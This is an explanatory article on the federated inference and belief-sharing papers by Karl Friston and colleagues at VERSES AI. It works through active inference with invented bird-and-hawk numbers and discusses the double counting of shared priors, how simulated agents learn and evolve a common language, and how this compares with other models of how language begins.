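# Federated inference and belief sharing in the work of Karl Friston and VERSES AI

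## Active inference, VERSES and the papers

Federated inference is a way for several agents to reason together. Each agent has the same kind of internal model of the world, broadcasts its current beliefs, and takes in what the others broadcast. An "agent" here is a simulated creature or machine that receives observations, forms beliefs and acts on them. A "belief" is a set of probabilities and need not be conscious.

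In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) claim that agents with a common model can pool their beliefs. They illustrate the idea with three birds that watch for predators, each seeing only part of the horizon. If all three call out where they believe a predator is, their shared belief can be more precise than any single bird's. They also claim that agents can acquire the language they need for this, either from others who already speak it or by developing one among themselves. They argue that all of this follows when each agent minimises one quantity, variational free energy. Their evidence comes from small computer simulations.

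Some of the authors worked at VERSES AI, a company that hoped to build networks of people and machines on the same principle. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the company's laboratory first released in December 2022, describes that goal. The mathematics of belief sharing developed alongside a business plan but does not depend on it.

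### Active inference with one bird

The papers are all based on active inference, the theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts so that its model of the world explains its observations well. The simplest case is a single bird looking for a hawk.

The hawk is to the left, straight ahead or to the right. Its position is a hidden state, which the bird cannot see directly and has to infer from an observation, such as a flicker of movement at the right-hand edge of its view. To do this, the bird needs a generative model, which holds the bird's probabilities for where the hawk is, how the hawk tends to move, and what the bird would see in each case. The model is called generative because, given a position for the hawk, it generates the sort of thing the bird would observe. Inference runs the model in reverse, from an observation to the hawk's probable position.

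What the bird believes before the flicker is its prior. The probability of the flicker under each hypothesis is the likelihood, and what the bird believes afterwards is the posterior. With some invented numbers:

| Hawk's position | Prior | Likelihood of the flicker | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Ahead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

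The last column comes from dividing each product by their total, 0.25. This is Bayes' rule, and the bird, which had thought the right the least likely place, now thinks it the most likely. Active inference puts the same step in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

posterior = softmax(log likelihood + log prior)

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so that they are probabilities again. Friston and colleagues call each term inside the brackets a "message". In their full version, the likelihood term adds up messages from all the agent's senses, and the prior term has two parts, one from beliefs about the previous moment and one from beliefs about the next. This additive form makes belief sharing easy to write down, because another agent's beliefs can be included as further terms.

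Three positions make for trivial arithmetic. Add how close the hawk is, whether it is a hawk at all, and which way the bird is facing, and the combinations multiply until the exact calculation becomes too expensive. Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics, replaces the calculation with a search. The agent starts from a candidate belief and adjusts it until its variational free energy stops falling:

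variational free energy = complexity − accuracy

In symbols, with *Q* for the candidate belief, *s* for the hidden state and *o* for the observation, F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]. Complexity, the first term, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; here it measures how far the bird has moved from its prior. Accuracy is the average log probability of the flicker, weighted by how much the bird believes in each position. Three possible reactions to the flicker score as follows, in natural units of information:

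| Reaction | Belief (left, ahead, right) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | −1.71 | 1.71 |
| Follow Bayes' rule | 0.20, 0.24, 0.56 | 0.34 | −1.05 | 1.39 |
| Become certain of "right" | 0, 0, 1 | 1.61 | −0.36 | 1.97 |

The stubborn bird's belief has zero complexity but explains the flicker badly. The jumpy bird's belief explains it best, but its complexity is so high that its free energy is higher than if the bird had ignored the flicker. Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible free energy, because free energy also equals the surprise of the observation (minus the logarithm of its overall probability, here 0.25) plus the gap between the candidate belief and the exact posterior, and that gap is never negative. When the belief matches the posterior, the gap is zero and free energy equals the surprise, 1.39 in this case. Friston and colleagues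 write at one point that free energy is zero when the two match, which is inconsistent with their equation.

Researchers outside Friston's school use all of this too. In machine learning, they maximise the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound", as Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues note in *Belief sharing* (2024). Active inference adds an account of action in the same terms.

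The bird cannot score an observation it has not yet made, so it decides where to look next by scoring each option's expected free energy. This is lower when the action should yield more information and more of the outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a direct look settles whether the hawk is in that spot. Looking right, where the bird puts the probability at 0.56, should yield 0.69 units of information, close to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Looking left should yield 0.50, since the bird already leans towards thinking the hawk is not there. A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities of choosing each action, and the bird will look right more often.

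Preferences enter the score as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. A bird with a strong prior against seeing hawks would have some reason to look elsewhere, which would conflict with seeking information. This conflict does not arise in the three-bird simulations, because the birds' gaze follows information gain alone. The score can also be split into risk, which is the distance between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity, which is how little its observations reveal about their causes. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues give switching on the lights in a dark room as an example of reducing ambiguity.

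So far the bird's likelihood table has been given, but an agent can also learn one by counting how often each observation occurs with each state. Suppose the bird hears a rustle along with the flicker, and has never connected that sound with hawks. Its table for the sound has two rows, "rustle" and "silence", and a column for each position of the hawk, with a count of 1 in every cell. Because all the counts are equal, the rustle doesn't change the bird's posterior, which is still 0.20, 0.24 and 0.56 from the flicker. The bird now adds those three numbers to the "rustle" row. Each likelihood is a cell divided by the total of its column, so the probability of a rustle when the hawk is on the right has risen from 0.5 to 1.56/2.56, or 0.61. For a hawk on the left it has risen only to 1.20/2.20, or 0.55. After enough flickers and rustles, the bird will be able to use the sound by itself to infer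 where the hawk is.

Statisticians call these running totals Dirichlet counts, after the probability distribution they define. The larger the counts are, the less one observation changes the likelihoods. If the bird had started with 100 in each cell, one rustle would have left every likelihood at about 0.50. Friston and colleagues start their naive learner with a count of one in every cell, so they describe it as impressionable. A bird can learn what calls mean in the same way, by counting another bird's calls instead of rustles.

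An agent in these papers keeps separate beliefs about hidden states, courses of action and the entries in its tables. Updating the first is called perception, the second planning and the third learning.

Friston connects this method to a much larger claim, the free energy principle. In the white paper, he and his co-authors argue that anything that persists as a distinct object behaves as if it were gathering evidence for a model of its surroundings. They extend the argument to collective intelligence at every scale, "from rocks to rockstars". The calculations in the bird example don't depend on this principle, so someone who doubts that it applies to rocks can still run the simulations and check whether sharing beliefs helps.

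### VERSES and Friston's role

VERSES described itself as a "cognitive computing" company. It issued announcements from Vancouver and had a research laboratory in Los Angeles. In 2022 its main product was KOSM, a "network operating system" that was to use active inference for planning and decisions. It later sold Genius, software for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. VERSES called its research programme "Shared Intelligence".

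Friston, a professor at University College London, was already famous for his work on brain imaging when he joined VERSES. He had invented several methods for analysing brain scans, including statistical parametric mapping (Fields Institute, *Distinguished Lecture Series*). On 1 December 2022, VERSES announced that he was joining as Chief Scientist (VERSES, 2022). He was to direct and oversee the company's research and development (CDO Magazine, *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist*). Two years later, VERSES extended his exclusive contract and added performance incentives (VERSES, 2024). He stayed until June 2026, when VERSES accepted his resignation and gave up AI research (VERSES, 2026).

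### The papers

Friston had been modelling communication for years before he joined VERSES. In *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, Friston and Frith (2015) simulated two songbirds that took turns singing and listening. When the birds started with different generative models, they adjusted them until each could predict the other. In *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020) simulated two agents that used words instead of song and played "Twenty Questions" until their beliefs about a scene agreed.

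In that game the agents could observe only each other's words. The 2020 paper set aside the question of how speakers reach consensus when they see different parts of the same scene, as the three birds do.

The white paper came out on 5 December 2022, four days after the announcement of Friston's appointment. A revised version is dated 12 January 2024, and the journal *Collective Intelligence* also published the paper. The paper lays out a programme of AI research "for the next decade (and beyond)", with active inference as the foundation and communication between agents as the main engineering problem. It contains no new experiment.

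In its press release, VERSES (2022) presented the white paper as the work of its research group "in association with" universities in six countries. All twenty authors list a VERSES address, including Gabriel René, then the chief executive. Thirteen also list a university or other research institute, such as University College London, Monash, Sussex, Oxford or the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior. Sakthivadivel writes in *verses lab* that the group received funding for its work from VERSES and from the Spatial Web Foundation, which develops the open specifications that KOSM used. The paper is a company's statement of its own strategy, written without outside researchers, though these ties do not make its argument wrong.

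*Federated inference and belief sharing* appeared online on 5 December 2023, exactly a year after the white paper, and in the January 2024 issue of *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* (volume 156). It is the technical core of the work, with equations for sharing beliefs and simulations of agents that use a language, learn one and develop one from nothing. The paper briefly mentions that the results might inform the design of "ecosystems of intelligent agents", but gives far more space to birdsong, evolution, linguistics and quantum information. The code is available as part of the free software package for statistical parametric mapping.

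Its eleven authors are a more mixed group. Friston, Conor Heins and Maxwell Ramstead had all signed the white paper as members of VERSES, and Tim Verbelen lists the company as his affiliation in the July 2024 paper. The other institutions on the paper include University College London, the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, and the Active Inference Institute in California. Thomas Parr and Christopher Frith had worked with Friston on the two forerunners at University College London.

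The third paper, *Belief sharing: a blessing or a curse*, appeared as a preprint on 2 July 2024. All six authors were affiliated with VERSES; Riddhi Pitliya was also at Oxford and Mahault Albarracin at the Université du Québec à Montréal. Friston was not one of the six, but Verbelen, who was, had co-written the paper whose method they criticise. Çatal and colleagues asked what agents should tell one another. They found that agents that broadcast their full posteriors can make each other increasingly confident without any new evidence, and they proposed that agents share only what their latest observation implies.

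## How agents pool their beliefs

A bird on its own has two terms to add up, its log likelihood and its log prior. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston and colleagues let a bird in company add one more thing:

new belief = softmax(own log likelihood + own log prior + sum of the others' log posteriors)

Each of those log posteriors is a log likelihood plus a log prior. If every bird hears every other, they all add up the same terms and reach the same belief. In effect, the birds multiply their beliefs together, position by position. The rule applies only to beliefs about the same hidden state in the same frame of reference, so "left" has to mean the same direction for every bird, whichever way it faces.

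Friston and colleagues show that the common belief minimises the birds' joint free energy. This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the joint free energy includes each bird's prior as well as its evidence. If three birds start with the same prior, that prior is counted three times.

### How this differs from pooling evidence

The bird that saw a flicker on the right now has a companion with the same prior. The companion looks left and sees nothing. The likelihood of seeing nothing is 0.2 if the hawk is on the left and 0.8 if it is anywhere else (these numbers are again invented).

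| Hawk's position | Common prior | First bird alone | Second bird alone | Belief sharing | One bird with both observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Ahead | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The last column shows the belief Bayes' rule gives a single bird that has made both observations. The companion's report should make the first bird more confident that the hawk is on the right, but belief sharing makes it slightly less confident, because the birds' shared prior favors the left and they have counted it twice.

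Friston and colleagues acknowledge that belief sharing differs from ordinary updating. In ordinary updating, they point out, agents take in each other's independent observations and can still disagree afterwards if their priors differ. In belief sharing, agents also inherit one another's priors, and Friston and colleagues liken the resulting consensus to a "hive mind". Sharing priors can be useful because a prior can hold real knowledge. If the second bird saw the hawk a minute ago, before the first arrived, that sighting is recorded only in the second bird's prior, and a report of its latest observation would leave it out.

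The word "federated" comes from federated learning, in which several parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their raw data. Each party uses its own data to compute an update to the model's parameters, typically a gradient, and sends only that. In federated inference, the agents already have a common model and send each other their beliefs about the current state of the world. Friston and colleagues think their approach has advantages: a full probability distribution gives the receiver more information than a noisy gradient, agents need to share only when expected free energy favours it, and a group that develops its own code keeps its messages private. They did not test these claims by comparing their approach with federated learning, and the agents in their bird simulation report constantly, whether or not anyone needs the information.

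### Why the birds have to call out

Connecting the birds' beliefs directly causes a problem for Friston's theory. In that theory, an agent is a separate thing because it has a Markov blanket, a set of variables between its inside and the rest of the world. A bird's blanket consists of its observations and actions. Once you know their values, you can learn nothing more about the bird's internal states from facts about the outside. If one bird's beliefs fed straight into another's, no blanket would separate the two, and Friston and colleagues conclude that the idea of an individual agent would no longer apply.

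So the birds have to communicate through something they can observe. Each broadcasts a call for every belief it shares, and the others treat the call as an observation, like a rustle in the leaves. A call carries much more information than an ordinary word because it conveys a probability for every possible state. The authors compare these probabilities to the loudness of different frequencies. A bird that is confident about where the hawk is will therefore be heard over quieter birds that have no idea.

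The birds turn beliefs into calls and back again using a language mapping, which the programmers supply in this first simulation. It pairs each state with one call and is the same for all the birds. The likelihood message that a listener gets from the chorus is therefore exactly the sum of the other birds' log posteriors, so each bird reaches the same conclusions as it did with direct wiring. The Markov blanket argument gives a reason for having language, but any fault in the direct rule remains when the birds use calls.

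### Three sentinels

Friston and colleagues tested whether calling helps by placing three simulated agents back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon. A "subject" occupies one of nine locations around them and either stands still or circles them clockwise or anticlockwise. It may be near or close, and a friend or a foe, but an agent can tell friend from foe only when the subject is close. The agents can't see movement, so they have to work it out from successive positions. They can look left, right or straight ahead.

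The three agents share their beliefs about the subject's location, its proximity and whether it is friendly. They do not share where they are looking, since that is a fact about each agent rather than their common world. They call out their beliefs just as new observations arrive, so each call is a prediction from the previous time step. An agent that has misjudged the subject's movement will therefore mislead the others about where it is.

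The authors ran one episode of eight time steps, in which the subject moved clockwise from the first location, and then replayed it with communication switched off. In both versions, the first agent saw the subject immediately, while the third could not see it until step five. The third agent was sure of the subject's location by step three when it could use what it had heard, but only at step five without communication.

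Communication lowered the agents' free energy almost throughout, but at step three the first agent's was slightly higher than it would have been without communication. This agent had the best view, while the other two had not yet had a clear one. The authors suggest that it was "a little distracted" by the others.

The simulation shows that agents can use the rule to pass information to others that need it. The test was easy, though, because the agents had correct models of their world and the sighting they shared was true. They also started with uninformative beliefs, so the first exchange had no informative prior to count twice.

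### Echo chambers and self-doubt

A harder test is to give the agents no new evidence. For example, two agents in a static world might each start by assigning a probability of 0.6 to some fact. In each round they exchange beliefs, and each uses the result as its prior for the next round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing posteriors | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
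| Sharing likelihoods | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the agents become nearly certain because every exchange squares the odds. The first step, to 0.69, would be correct if both agents had started at 0.5 and reached 0.6 on separate evidence. The second and third steps can't be justified, because each agent counts its own earlier opinion, passed back by the other, as new evidence. Confidence rises more slowly in a changing world, since the agents have to allow for changes between rounds. If the fact had a one in ten chance of flipping each time, the sequence would be 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87, still without any evidence.

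Friston and colleagues say their agents avoid counting their own log posteriors twice because they do not hear themselves. But the two agents in the example don't hear themselves either, and an agent's belief can still come back to it through another agent. The safeguard also doesn't stop agents from double counting a prior they shared from the start.

Seven months later, Çatal and other colleagues of Friston's at VERSES found the problem in simulation. In *Belief sharing*, agents search for an object on a network of connected locations. Each agent knows almost exactly where it is and has a sensor that detects, with 80% accuracy, whether the object is there. The agents share their beliefs about the object's location using the 2023 rule.

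In the first simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. The researchers restricted the agents' movement so that they could gather no further evidence about its location, but their confidence in those two locations still rose. The researchers call this an echo chamber, and report that agents usually stay in one unless they all change their beliefs enough at the same time.

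In the second simulation, four agents could move freely, and all were strongly but wrongly convinced that the object was at location 1. Each eventually went there and saw nothing, but could not rule the location out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt because each agent discounts its own observations in favour of what the others believe.

As a rough illustration of how strong the effect can be, suppose all four agents put the odds on location 1 at nine to one, then look there at once and see nothing. With this sensor, each look should divide the odds by four, so each agent on its own would drop to 2.25 to one. When they multiply their beliefs together, the odds come to about 26 to one, so the agents are more convinced that the object is there after four independent failures to find it. If they had pooled only the evidence, the odds would have been about 28 to one against.

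Çatal and colleagues propose a remedy called likelihood sharing, in which agents pool only their evidence. Each agent leaves its prior out of its message, so the others can treat the message as an additional observation. When the authors repeated the two simulations from the same starting beliefs, the echo chamber and the self-doubt both disappeared.

They also measured how often two agents found the object, with five runs for every combination of starting points and object locations. On average, the two methods did about equally well, and both beat agents that did not communicate. This fits the analysis, because the double counting caused by posterior sharing does most harm when the agents share a mistaken prior, and the find rate doesn't measure whether they were overconfident during the search.

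Friston and colleagues had themselves mentioned group failures, but in a different context. They warned in their 2023 paper that when animals share information only indirectly, as many do by watching each other move, this can amplify noisy or irrelevant signals. A group may then settle into a state where each member has minimised its own free energy but the group as a whole could do better. They contrasted such cases with the explicit sharing in their simulations, but explicit sharing can also amplify noise.

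*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) gives some support to the point about groups. It simulates active inference agents playing repeated games with two and three players. Each agent chose actions by its own expected free energy, and the group's total expected free energy did not always reach its minimum. However, unlike the three birds, players in such games can have conflicting interests.

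### Older remedies and newer rules

Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors met double counting decades ago. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, trace the standard correction to a 1994 method called the channel filter. For *n* agents with a common prior, it is

pooled belief ∝ product of all posteriors ÷ (common prior)^(n − 1)

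The division removes the surplus copies of the prior. In the example with two birds, it turns the belief-sharing column (0.12, 0.34, 0.54) into the correct one (0.06, 0.28, 0.66). Wu and colleagues prefer an equivalent method, in which each robot sends only the evidence it has gathered since the last exchange. This is close to likelihood sharing, but a robot that has been out of contact can still pass on everything it saw while away. The method also avoids having to count the copies of the prior.

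Their experiments help explain why the two methods tied in the object-finding task. In one experiment, three simulated rovers looked for valuable rocks. When the common prior was correct, multiplying posteriors distorted the rovers' beliefs but did not reduce their reward, which averaged 31.44 with or without the correction. When the researchers made the prior too pessimistic, the correction raised the accuracy of the rovers' beliefs from 0.72 to 0.95 and their reward from 26.5 to 30.9.

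Agents can still go wrong when their prior is correct. In another task, three robots mapped a field by measuring wherever they expected to learn most. Multiplying their posteriors tripled their confidence in the prior at every exchange, and they soon stopped exploring because there seemed to be nothing left to learn. Their final error was 0.73, compared with 0.33 with the correction. Overconfidence is a particular concern in active inference because it affects where an agent looks as well as what it believes.

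Wu and colleagues found a second kind of double counting, which no pooling rule can fix. Robots with identical beliefs pick the same spot to investigate, and each counts everything they will learn there as its own contribution. Friston's three sentinels likewise all turn towards the inferred location as far as their field of view allows. Wu and colleagues fixed this by having the robots commit to plans one after another, each announcing the evidence it expected to collect. This reduced the mapping error to 0.13. On real temperature readings, which fitted the robots' model badly, giving each robot its own territory worked better.

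Statisticians have a longer tradition of "opinion pooling". Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, name its two classic rules. The linear pool averages people's probabilities, and the logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean. Belief sharing resembles the logarithmic pool, but it gives every agent a weight of one, whereas the usual weights add up to one. With the usual weights, the two agents at 0.6 would stay at 0.6 however long they talked.

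Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, use this more cautious rule. They simulated two active inference agents exploring a grid of 400 cells. One had a laser sensor that measured distances but couldn't identify obstacles. The other had a camera that identified obstacles correctly 60% of the time but couldn't judge distance. After each step, both agents replaced their beliefs about the map with the geometric mean of their two sets of beliefs. Partway through, the researchers changed the contents of 30% of the cells. The agents that pooled their beliefs regained much of their accuracy within 60 steps, while agents working alone barely recovered.

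The geometric mean avoids echo chambers, but it treats independent observations as if they were repetitions. For the two birds, it gives a probability of only 0.44 that the hawk is on the right, when their combined evidence supports 0.66. A group that doesn't know how much its members' information overlaps may still prefer the geometric mean, because it errs toward underconfidence.

Agents may be able to pool their beliefs by exchanging a single sign instead of probabilities, as they do in *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026). The speaker proposes a word, and the listener adopts it or keeps her own with a probability that depends on how well each word fits what she has perceived. As long as the agents' perceptions and word meanings stay fixed, this procedure is consistent with a pooled belief that counts the common prior only once. It doesn't guarantee that the two agents will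 end up using the same word.

Sharing evidence assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the same swaying branch fools two birds, adding their reports together counts one mistake twice. It also assumes that each agent knows what its observations mean. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides studied groups whose members share their beliefs and also the likelihood tables they use to interpret observations. In their example, people judge a vaccine by hospital admissions, and some expect an effective vaccine to prevent nearly every severe case. They will read good results as failure, and others can adopt their standard. In the model, the tables converge on a common version, shaped mostly by the most influential members, and no amount of data can correct it. An accurate common table can rescue a group that would otherwise have gone wrong, but a mistaken one can make the whole group certain of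 something it would have rejected had its members shared only their beliefs.

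## How a shared language is learned and how it arises

The three sentinels could pool their beliefs because the programmers had given them the same language mapping, a table they use both to make calls and to interpret them. The table has a row for each call and a column for each hidden state, and each cell holds the probability of that call in that state. The table for location has nine rows and nine columns. Any table that gives each location its own call works, as long as all the birds have the same one.

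Friston and colleagues make three claims about where such a table could come from and what it is good for, each with its own simulation. An agent can learn the table from others who already use it, a group can develop one when no member has it, and an agent that already knows the words can use them to learn to see. In the first two simulations, the learners can see but don't know any words, while in the third, the learner knows the words but can't make sense of what it sees. None of the simulations starts with agents that lack both abilities.

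### Learning from speakers

In the first simulation, one of the sentinels has a child that sees and hears everything its parent does. The child's vision works, but every cell in its language tables holds a count of one, so the calls mean nothing to it. Like the bird with the rustle, it learns by counting which calls it hears when it believes the subject is in each location.

After 32 episodes of 16 steps each (about two minutes of simulated time in total), the child's tables nearly matched its parent's. The child learned little from some episodes, because no agent can tell a friend from a foe until the subject comes close.

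The child then took its parent's place, the next parent had a child, and so on until children had replaced all three adults. The language was almost unchanged, with slight blurring in the words for proximity and friendliness. The paper describes this as transmission over four generations, but it is a weak test because each adult was replaced only once and every child's parent was one of the original speakers. A longer chain would show whether the blurring builds up.

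### Which observations an agent records

These agents treat recording an observation as an action and score it by expected free energy, so they don't record every pairing of call and location as a simple counter would. For a table of counts, when the agents prefer no outcome over another, that score is the negative of the table's mutual information, which measures how much hearing a call reduces uncertainty about the state.

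The agent works out what its table would look like with the new pairing added, and compares the mutual information before and after. It then adds the observation multiplied by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × gain in mutual information))

The number α sets how sensitive the agent is to changes in mutual information. A pairing that produces no change gets a weight of one half. When α is large, the agent in effect records only the pairings that raise mutual information.

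In an invented example, a table of two locations and two calls has a count of 8 for each usual pairing and 1 for each unusual one. Its mutual information is 0.34 natural units. One more usual pairing would raise this to 0.36, and one more unusual pairing would lower it to 0.26. An agent with a large α records the usual pairing and ignores the unusual one, although both happened.

Friston and colleagues concede that this "may seem odd". They argue that an agent's table also governs what it says, so a group that commits to precise tables will produce precise calls and make its own expectations come true. That is reasonable for words, which are conventions, but riskier for facts the agent can't change, such as what a hawk looks like.

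The agents also forget by shrinking all their counts a little after each update, so the total levels off at 32 and recent experience outweighs older experience. This lets a learner keep up with speakers who are also still learning.

### A language from nothing

In the second simulation, the researchers gave all three agents language tables filled with ones plus random noise, and ran 512 episodes. By about episode 128, the agents' tables for location were nearly identical. Their language differed from the one in the earlier simulations, so agents from the two groups would not have understood each other.

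The equations imply a feedback loop. Suppose one bird is, by chance, slightly more likely to give call 7 for location 3. When the others also believe the subject is there, they hear call 7 a little more often and add it to their column for location 3. They use the same table to choose their own calls, so they then give call 7 more often for that location, and the first bird hears it back.

A second process, Bayesian model reduction, sharpens the tables by checking whether a simpler prior would have explained the same data better. It has four steps:

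1. The agent proposes a new prior, shifting its starting counts in the direction that raises mutual information. This tends to shrink the cells that blur one state into another.
2. It works out the counts it would now have if it had started from the new prior, by adding the difference between the two priors to its current counts. It doesn't have to replay the data.
3. It compares how probable the data would have been under each prior.
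4. It averages the two, giving more weight to the prior that did better.

The comparison in the third step is

ΔF = ln B(current counts) + ln B(new prior) − ln B(old prior) − ln B(revised counts)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics, and a negative result favours the new prior. Say that an agent has heard call A eight times at some location and never call B. A prior with one count for each call gives that run a probability of 0.11. A prior with one count for A and 0.1 for B gives it 0.77, so the agent leans heavily towards the second. If it adopts that prior outright, its probability of hearing B there drops from 10% to about 1%. But a single B after the eight As would tip the comparison the other way, 0.011 to 0.008.

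Unlike the rule for recording observations, pruning therefore depends on how well the simpler table fits the evidence. However, the agent can test that table only against observations it chose to record.

The finished language had one flaw, which was that locations 5 and 6 shared a call. The mutual information levelled off at about 2 nats, or three bits. The maximum for nine equally likely locations is ln 9, or about 2.20 nats. Using the same call for two of them lowers that maximum by about 0.15, to 2.04, so the shared call explains most of the shortfall.

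Two details make the result harder to judge. Friston and colleagues report counts of about 80 in single cells, which is inconsistent with a limit of 32 on the whole table. They also present only one run, so it isn't clear how often a group would merge more words or fail to agree.

### Learning to see by listening

In the third simulation, all three agents know the language, but one is a novice whose visual tables hold only ones and random noise. It knows which way it is looking, but not what a subject at a given place looks like. When it can hear the other two agents' calls, its inferences become indistinguishable from theirs after about 64 episodes. When it cannot hear them, it still has not caught up after 512 episodes.

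The words work as labels. A novice that hears where the subject is can associate what it sees with that location, while a deaf one has to infer both the subject's location and its appearance from the same blurred evidence. Friston and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to read by showing pictures and speaking their names. The gap between the two novices is striking, but the supervisors were always competent. A novice with mistaken supervisors would associate its observations with the wrong locations, much as the groups studied by Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides converged on a bad common table.

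### What the simulations build in

The paper's abstract claims that "language is an emergent property of free energy minimisation". How much this claim explains depends on what the agents had before they started communicating.

The simulated agents have many advantages in learning a shared language. They all divide the horizon into the same nine locations, in the same frame of reference, so they never have to decide what to name or how finely to divide it. Their vision works, so they can check a call against what they see. Each kind of belief has its own channel, so a listener knows whether an unfamiliar call refers to a place or a danger. The calls, unlike human words, carry full sets of probabilities. The authors think agents could manage without a common frame of reference if each had its own translation table, but they did not simulate this.

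The agents also control only where they look. Their beliefs determine what they broadcast, so a bird can't lie, or keep quiet to avoid attracting the hawk. The simulations therefore don't explain why animals with partly conflicting interests would tell each other the truth. In their discussion, Friston and colleagues appeal to people's wish to be like those around them, which is an assumption about human psychology and not a result of the model.

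The agents also have a prior in favour of precise tables. The authors acknowledge that agents acquire precise mappings "because this is what they expect to acquire a priori", and that pruning is guaranteed to favour them. The precision of the resulting words is therefore unsurprising. This step doesn't need the free energy principle, since anyone could design an agent to prefer informative tables. A run without the preference would have shown how much it contributed to this result, but the paper doesn't report one.

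The agents came to agree on a language because they learned from one another, not because the agreement was built in. The prior doesn't favour any particular call for any particular location, so three agents with different random tables could have ended up with three precise languages that were useless for communicating with each other. This shows that agents that already have the same concepts can settle on common labels for them, which is a real result but a narrower one than the abstract suggests. Even then, the labels will carry the same double counting that *Belief sharing* found when agents pool posteriors.

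### Where the words get their meaning

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words come to be about things in the world, not just other words. Friston and colleagues think their account dissolves it. If a word declares a belief, and beliefs are about discrete states of the world, then the word's meaning is the belief it expresses.

This mostly moves the problem from words to internal states, because something still has to make an agent's internal state number 3 be about a place on the horizon. In the simulations, the programmers did that when they wrote the visual tables. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) makes this point about Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could obey commands such as going to the next room and approaching a pyramid. Shakey's designers had worked out every connection between its words and the world. By Steels's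 standard, a robot has solved the problem only if it makes its own meanings and links them to its words itself. The child in the first simulation would fail because it learned an existing language from examples. The three agents that developed a language meet the standard for their words but not for their concepts.

The novice that learned to see comes closer to the standard because it built its own visual table, but it started with the right set of states and with words already attached to them. Steels thought his own robots had met the standard, although in a 2012 talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, he considered some aspects solved and others unsolved.

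Friston and colleagues also concede that their treatment falls short of linguistics. They suggest that grammar should mirror the structure of the speaker's world model, but their agents have no grammar, only three simultaneous one-word calls. For the 2020 "Twenty Questions" simulation, Friston and colleagues wrote the sentence structures by hand and left language learning for later.

In *Transcendental model selection*, Rahman and Pashea (2026) make a different criticism, arguing that shared meaning can't explain why language is so closely tied to identity. Infants prefer speakers with familiar accents from six months, before they understand much speech. Rahman and Pashea's explanation, which traces symbolic thought to morality, is speculative, and they only outline a simulation to test it. But their observation still holds, and a model in which every agent belongs to one group can't account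 for it.

### Other models of how language begins

The best-known alternative is the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who can't see the state chooses an action. Both do well if the action suits the state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) lists what Lewis assumed: common interests, rational choice, and particular differences in what the players can perceive and do. It adds that he seemed to need a great many assumptions to explain rather simple signalling.

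Later versions replace rational choice with evolution. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) found that evolution can lead to communication but also to only partial communication. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2010) contrasts full signalling systems with "partial pooling", in which some states share a signal. The call that covers both location 5 and location 6 looks like a mild case of partial pooling.

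The agents in Steels's language games start without shared concepts. In one game, two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker picks a sample, finds a category that sets it apart from the rest, and names the category. The hearer points to the sample it thinks the speaker meant, and the speaker confirms or rejects the choice. The robots develop their own colour categories as they play, but they need bodies, a cooperative script and feedback on each attempt.

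In collective predictive coding, agents don't need that feedback. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, treats a language as inferred by a society from its members' combined experience. Agents looking at the same object propose words to each other and accept or reject them. This is the same exchange of single signs that can pool beliefs. With the right acceptance rule, the resulting words are samples from the belief a Bayesian observer would hold if it had everyone's perceptions.

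Taniguchi admits there isn't yet enough evidence that human language works this way, and *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) still calls it an open question. The best support so far comes from *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023), a study of people playing a similar game. The rule was better than the alternatives the researchers compared at predicting when players would accept a partner's word.

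| Model | What the agents have in common at the start | What they exchange | Why they come to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis signalling game | States, signals and interests | One signal | Rational choice or, later, evolution |
| Steels's language games | A cooperative script | A word and a gesture | Feedback on success |
| Collective predictive coding | Attention to the same object | One word | Listeners favour words that fit what they perceive |
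| Friston's emergence simulation | Hidden states, frame of reference and channels | Full probability distributions | Each learns from the others' calls and prefers informative tables |

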